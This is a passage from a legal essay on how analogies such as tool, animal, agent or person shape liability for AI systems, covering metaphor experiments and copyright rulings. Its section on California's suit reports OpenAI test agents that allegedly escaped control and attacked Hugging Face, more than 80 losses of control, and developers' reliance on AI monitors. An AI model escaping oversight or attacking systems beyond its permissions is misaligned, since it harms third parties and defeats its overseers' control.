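Personhood also raises the question in *Berkey* of when a parent company is liable for what its subsidiary does. Suppose the restaurant chain had put its purchasing agent into a separate company, Fishbuyer LLC, with $500 in the bank. The florist sues Fishbuyer, wins, and collects the $500. To get the rest, she must persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil and make the chain pay. She has a much better argument than Berkey had that the separation is a fraud, because Fishbuyer cannot pay the full judgment, whereas the subsidiary in *Berkey* was solvent.

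She could also argue, under Cardozo's agency test, that Fishbuyer was merely the chain's agent. The chain wrote Fishbuyer's instructions, supplies its money and can switch it off, which is more control than most parent companies have over subsidiaries run by people. Personhood would protect the chain best if it had given up that control, but then nobody would be supervising Fishbuyer. A legislature that created AI persons would therefore need rules on minimum assets and owner liability from the start.

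### The essential term in each rule

Under Cardozo's method, a judge who calls the purchasing agent a tool or a horse must still define the essential term in the legal rule. The table lists the main term for each frame and the facts that would help settle its meaning.

| Frame | Essential term | Facts to look for in the florist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (the chain) | ordinary care | What limits and approvals the chain set, and what similar businesses do |
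| Tool (the developer) | defect | What the developer's tests showed, and what a safer design would have cost |
| Animal | reason to know | Earlier incidents with the same model, and who had heard of them |
| Agent | scope of employment | Whether cancelling the booking served the task that the chain assigned |
| Person | control | Who funded, instructed and could stop the entity, and whether it could pay likely claims |

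Whatever the judge called the agent, the florist's lawyer would want much of the same evidence, including the chain's instructions, the agent's logs and the developer's test results. The choice of frame matters most when the evidence shows that everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the harm. The chain would then pay under the rule for wild animals and probably under the rule for employees. The florist would probably get little or nothing under the negligence rule, or if the agent were a legal person with no money. A judge who writes only that the agent "is a tool" has decided who bears an unforeseeable loss without justifying the decision.

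### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days in July, while the company was testing experimental models.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the models as tools. It describes them as "complex software," puts the word "agents" in quotation marks when it first appears, calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack," and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies." *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion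 that we can pass off the blame to machines." His lawyers also allege that the attack was "entirely foreseeable." It makes sense to stress this because California's section 1714.46 stops defendants from blaming an autonomous machine but lets them dispute foreseeability.

The lawyers' wording is less consistent than their theory. The same lawyers write that agents "escaped" and attacked in "swarms," and that OpenAI was "well aware" that its models behave unpredictably and can be destructive. A plaintiff would make a similar claim against the owner of an animal known to be dangerous. Evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger could matter under either description. According to the state, OpenAI has acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

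California sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. These claims differ from the florist's. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit that includes negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance. California is seeking court orders, the surrender of any improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It is not seeking damages for Hugging Face, and the court can probably decide the case without settling what an AI agent is in law.

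The court will have to decide what OpenAI should have done. California alleges that OpenAI tested its models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and the key word, "adequate," needs the kind of definition that Cardozo demanded. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems, and said it was adding more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The state may argue that OpenAI could have taken these precautions earlier. OpenAI may point to what its competitors do. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress from testing groups such as the nonprofit METR that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If that is normal practice, the court will have to decide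 whether it is adequate.

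## Do metaphors sway legal decisions, and can courts guard against them?

Lawyers choose their comparisons as though they affect the result, but we can't tell from a published opinion whether the judge would have ruled differently without a particular comparison. Psychologists can get closer to an answer by giving similar groups of people the same facts in different words.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

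In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Some read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and others read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74 percent of the beast group mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The rest favored social reforms such as better schools. The metaphor made a difference of 18 percentage points, but most students in both groups favored enforcement.

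Only 3 percent of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics. If judges are like these students, a judge could give an honest account of her reasons and still leave out the comparison that influenced her.

In a second experiment, changing only the word "beast" to "virus" in the opening sentence had a similar effect. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. When it opened the report, 40 percent of the beast group chose to look further into the police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. When the same sentence came at the end, the choice of metaphor made no significant difference.

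Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands with 253 people and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. They added a version that called crime only a "problem," and they tested the text with and without its other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems." Participants ranked five policies after reading, and in the first two experiments they also ranked them beforehand. Reading about crime increased their support for enforcement whichever version they saw. The choice of metaphor made no detectable difference, even in the largest experiment, which had enough participants to pick up a small effect.

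The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that one of the five policies was in the wrong category. Steen and colleagues had counted neighborhood watch programs as enforcement, as the earlier studies had, but people surveyed in 2014 saw these programs more as social reform. After reclassifying the programs, Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from the largest Steen experiment with new data of their own and found that 34.0 percent of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 percent of the virus group. They also ran a simpler test in which 521 people chose between police patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent in the virus group.

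The reply is reasonable, but it also shows that the finding depends on the classification used, since the combined data showed an effect in the opposite direction under the old one. The two-option test avoids this problem, but the metaphor's effect in it was less than 8 points. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had described the effect as larger than the difference in opinion between Democrats and Republicans, but in the two-option test the parties differed by about 22 points. A metaphor can probably sway some people's judgment, which would matter most in a close case.

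### Experiments on AI

In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and said it was "not the product of a human mind." The French art collective Obvious had selected, printed and sold the image, apparently using code by a young programmer, Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money. The sale led Epstein, Levine and colleagues to test, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), whether describing an AI system as an agent changes how people divide credit and blame. One group read about a human artist using an AI tool, and another about an AI artist that acted for itself. Some participants learned that the work had sold at a prestigious auction, and others that it had infringed copyright and drawn a fine.

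Participants who read the agent version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. When they divided $400,000 in proceeds or fines among the people involved, they also allocated more to the technologist and less to the artist. This only partly supports Richards and Smart's worry about the Android Fallacy, because participants blamed the user less but the designer more.

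Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions differed in more than wording. The AI described as an artist also did more on its own, so participants may have been responding sensibly to different facts. A court should consider how much a system did without human direction, regardless of what the system is called.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, kept the facts closer to constant. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.," a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed the advice went to hospital, and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error," and in the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." On a scale up to 100, the students rated the AI's responsibility at about 50 on average in the first version and 49 in the second.

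Petersen and Almor did find an effect once their statistical model accounted for experience with AI. Students with little experience blamed the AI more when the wording made it an agent, while more experienced students did not. In the model, the agent wording also reduced the company's share of responsibility, but the company's average rating was slightly higher in that version, at 72 compared with 69. This is weak evidence that a company can escape blame by changing the wording.

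A larger experiment points to an even smaller effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected usable responses from 815 people, most of whom read several pages about AI in either humanlike or plainer language. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think," and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them." Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The humanlike wording had little or no effect on these rankings or on most of the other opinions measured. A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society, so a single reading could change some opinions.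 Hou and colleagues caution that repeated exposure to humanlike language might still have an effect.

People may respond more to what an AI system does than to how someone describes it. In some scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second party decided to hack banks. Participants blamed the party that did the hacking more, whether it was a human or an AI.

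All these participants were lay people, not judges. A judge hears each side attack the other's comparisons, must apply a legal rule and give written reasons, and may face reversal on appeal. Calo found that American judges often shared an outdated picture of robots, but his study could not establish that this picture had changed the outcome of a case. Lay reactions matter more directly when a jury decides the case.

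In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in cases involving generative AI. They did not vary the wording, so the study did not test the effect of metaphor. About 36 percent of the jurors blamed the AI system itself in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

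With the AI removed, many jurors shifted some of its share of fault to the user or the victim instead of assigning it all to the company that had deployed the AI. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one juror had assigned 15 percent of the fault to the AI, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 10 to the victim. Without the AI, the juror reduced the company's share to 30 percent and raised the user's to 45 and the victim's to 25. Such shifts occurred in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts. They can cost victims money, because under a common American rule a victim's own share of fault reduces her damages. A judge who tells jurors that the AI is not a person may therefore also need to explain whose conduct they should examine instead.

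### Is there any neutral wording?

Steen and colleagues used "Crime is a problem" as their neutral version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that no neutral version exists. People they surveyed thought "problem" made crime sound much less severe than "beast" or "virus" did, so replacing the metaphor did not make the description neutral.

The law professor Steven Winter makes a similar argument about law in general. Drawing on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, he holds that people understand abstract matters through physical experience, so legal thought is metaphorical throughout. One of his examples is "standing," the requirement that people who sue show a sufficient stake in the dispute. The word suggests an individual on her feet before a judge. Winter argues that this picture encouraged judges to think of lawsuits as private quarrels and neglect injuries that people suffer as a group.

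If Winter is right, Cardozo could not examine metaphors without using them. His warning was itself made of metaphors, and even "operation," the essential term he wanted defined, is partly figurative when applied to a company. A company operates a streetcar only because the law treats certain people's acts as the company's own.

Even if judges can't escape metaphor altogether, they can compare one metaphor with another and ask what each implies. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), people who deliberately compared the metaphors of crime as a beast and crime as a virus could work out which policies each one supported. After comparing metaphors, judges can check each one's implications against the legal rule and the evidence. For example, a court can use payroll records to establish who paid the motormen, even if "operation" is figurative.

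Comparing metaphors will not expose a flaw they share. A judge deciding whether an AI system is more like a hammer or a horse may overlook the developer's software updates, because neither comparison brings them to mind.

### Two judges and the schoolchildren

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about the same comparison within two days. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered whether training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. One statutory factor is the effect of the copying on the potential market for the original work, and the authors feared that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to teaching schoolchildren to write, which might be said to cause the same "explosion of competing works." In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

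Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product with which one person can generate countless competing works in a small fraction of the usual time. He called the comparison an "inapt analogy" and thought Alsup had used it to dismiss the most important factor in the fair use analysis.

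Chhabria compared the child and the model by their effect on the market, which the statute makes relevant. Schoolchildren may grow up to write some competing novels, but slowly, and each of them has to do the work. If the question is how many sales existing authors will lose, speed and volume matter a great deal. Alsup's best answer is that copyright forbids copying but does not guarantee sales, so an author who loses readers to a new and different book has no complaint, however quickly it was produced. Chhabria's criticism exposed but did not resolve the judges' disagreement about which market effects count, which resembles Cardozo and Crane's disagreement about what counts as operating a railway.

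The comparison to a human learner affected the rulings less than its prominence suggests. Both judges thought that training a model was a very different use of the books from reading them, which favored the companies, and both companies won on training. Chhabria expected that authors could often win by showing that AI-generated works would flood their market, but these authors had offered no meaningful evidence of this. He said that they had "made the wrong arguments." In *Bartz*, the comparison did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated books, and Alsup let that claim proceed.

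In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning about schoolchildren. Chhabria's ruling did not end *Kadrey*, because the authors also alleged that Meta had distributed their books while downloading them from file-sharing networks. Without a final judgment, they could not appeal immediately.

### Practical safeguards

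The simplest safeguard is to look for a rival comparison before accepting the first one. In the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, Matthijs Maas groups them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what effects it has. He doesn't want lawyers to stop using analogies, but he worries about policymakers adopting them without asking what they leave out or which policies they make seem natural. A law clerk who reads in a brief that a model learns like a student could use such a list to find a comparison that supports the opposite conclusion, and then ask which of the two fits the rule in dispute.

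Judges could also establish the facts before they turn to the parties' comparisons. The crime experiments give this some support, since the metaphor had an effect at the start of the report but not at the end. That is weak evidence for changing how courts work, but writing the statement of facts first, in plain terms, would take little extra effort.

Some metaphors are harder to notice because they have become technical terms. Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and colleagues (2025) examine "intelligence," "black box" and "hallucinations" as metaphors in AI regulation. Calling a false answer a hallucination may suggest that the model perceives things, a criticism that Hou and colleagues also mention. "Black box" may lead a regulator to assume that nobody can find out what a system did, although a court can order its developer to produce logs and test results. Regulators could write "false output"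 instead of "hallucination," and replace "black box" with a statement of exactly which information is unavailable and to whom. The experiments give little reason to expect that this would change many minds, but it would make the rules clearer.

Legislatures can go further and define AI by what it does. The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems that work with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and the US standards agency NIST use similar definitions. People can apply these definitions without deciding whether an AI system resembles a hammer, a horse or an employee.

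But these definitions can miss what makes a system dangerous. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that talk of "levels" makes autonomy sound like a dial. In their view, the important change comes when a developer connects a model to outside tools and runs it in a loop, so that it acts, observes the result and acts again. An older model with permission to alter a database has considerable agency in this sense, even though a very advanced model that only writes text has none. They want regulators to look at a system's instructions, its permissions and the barriers around it.

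Osmond and Jego criticize regulators for describing AI in human terms, but their own alternative also uses metaphor. It defines an agentic system as one that perceives its context and plans within "guardrails." They also call an agent's intermediate steps "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer." A court that accepted this as generally true would give developers a strong defense against negligence claims, even when the developers' own tests had revealed the danger.

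A better definition would still only establish which systems a statute covers. The restaurant chain's purchasing agent would probably meet the EU's definition, but that would not determine who pays for the florist's flowers.
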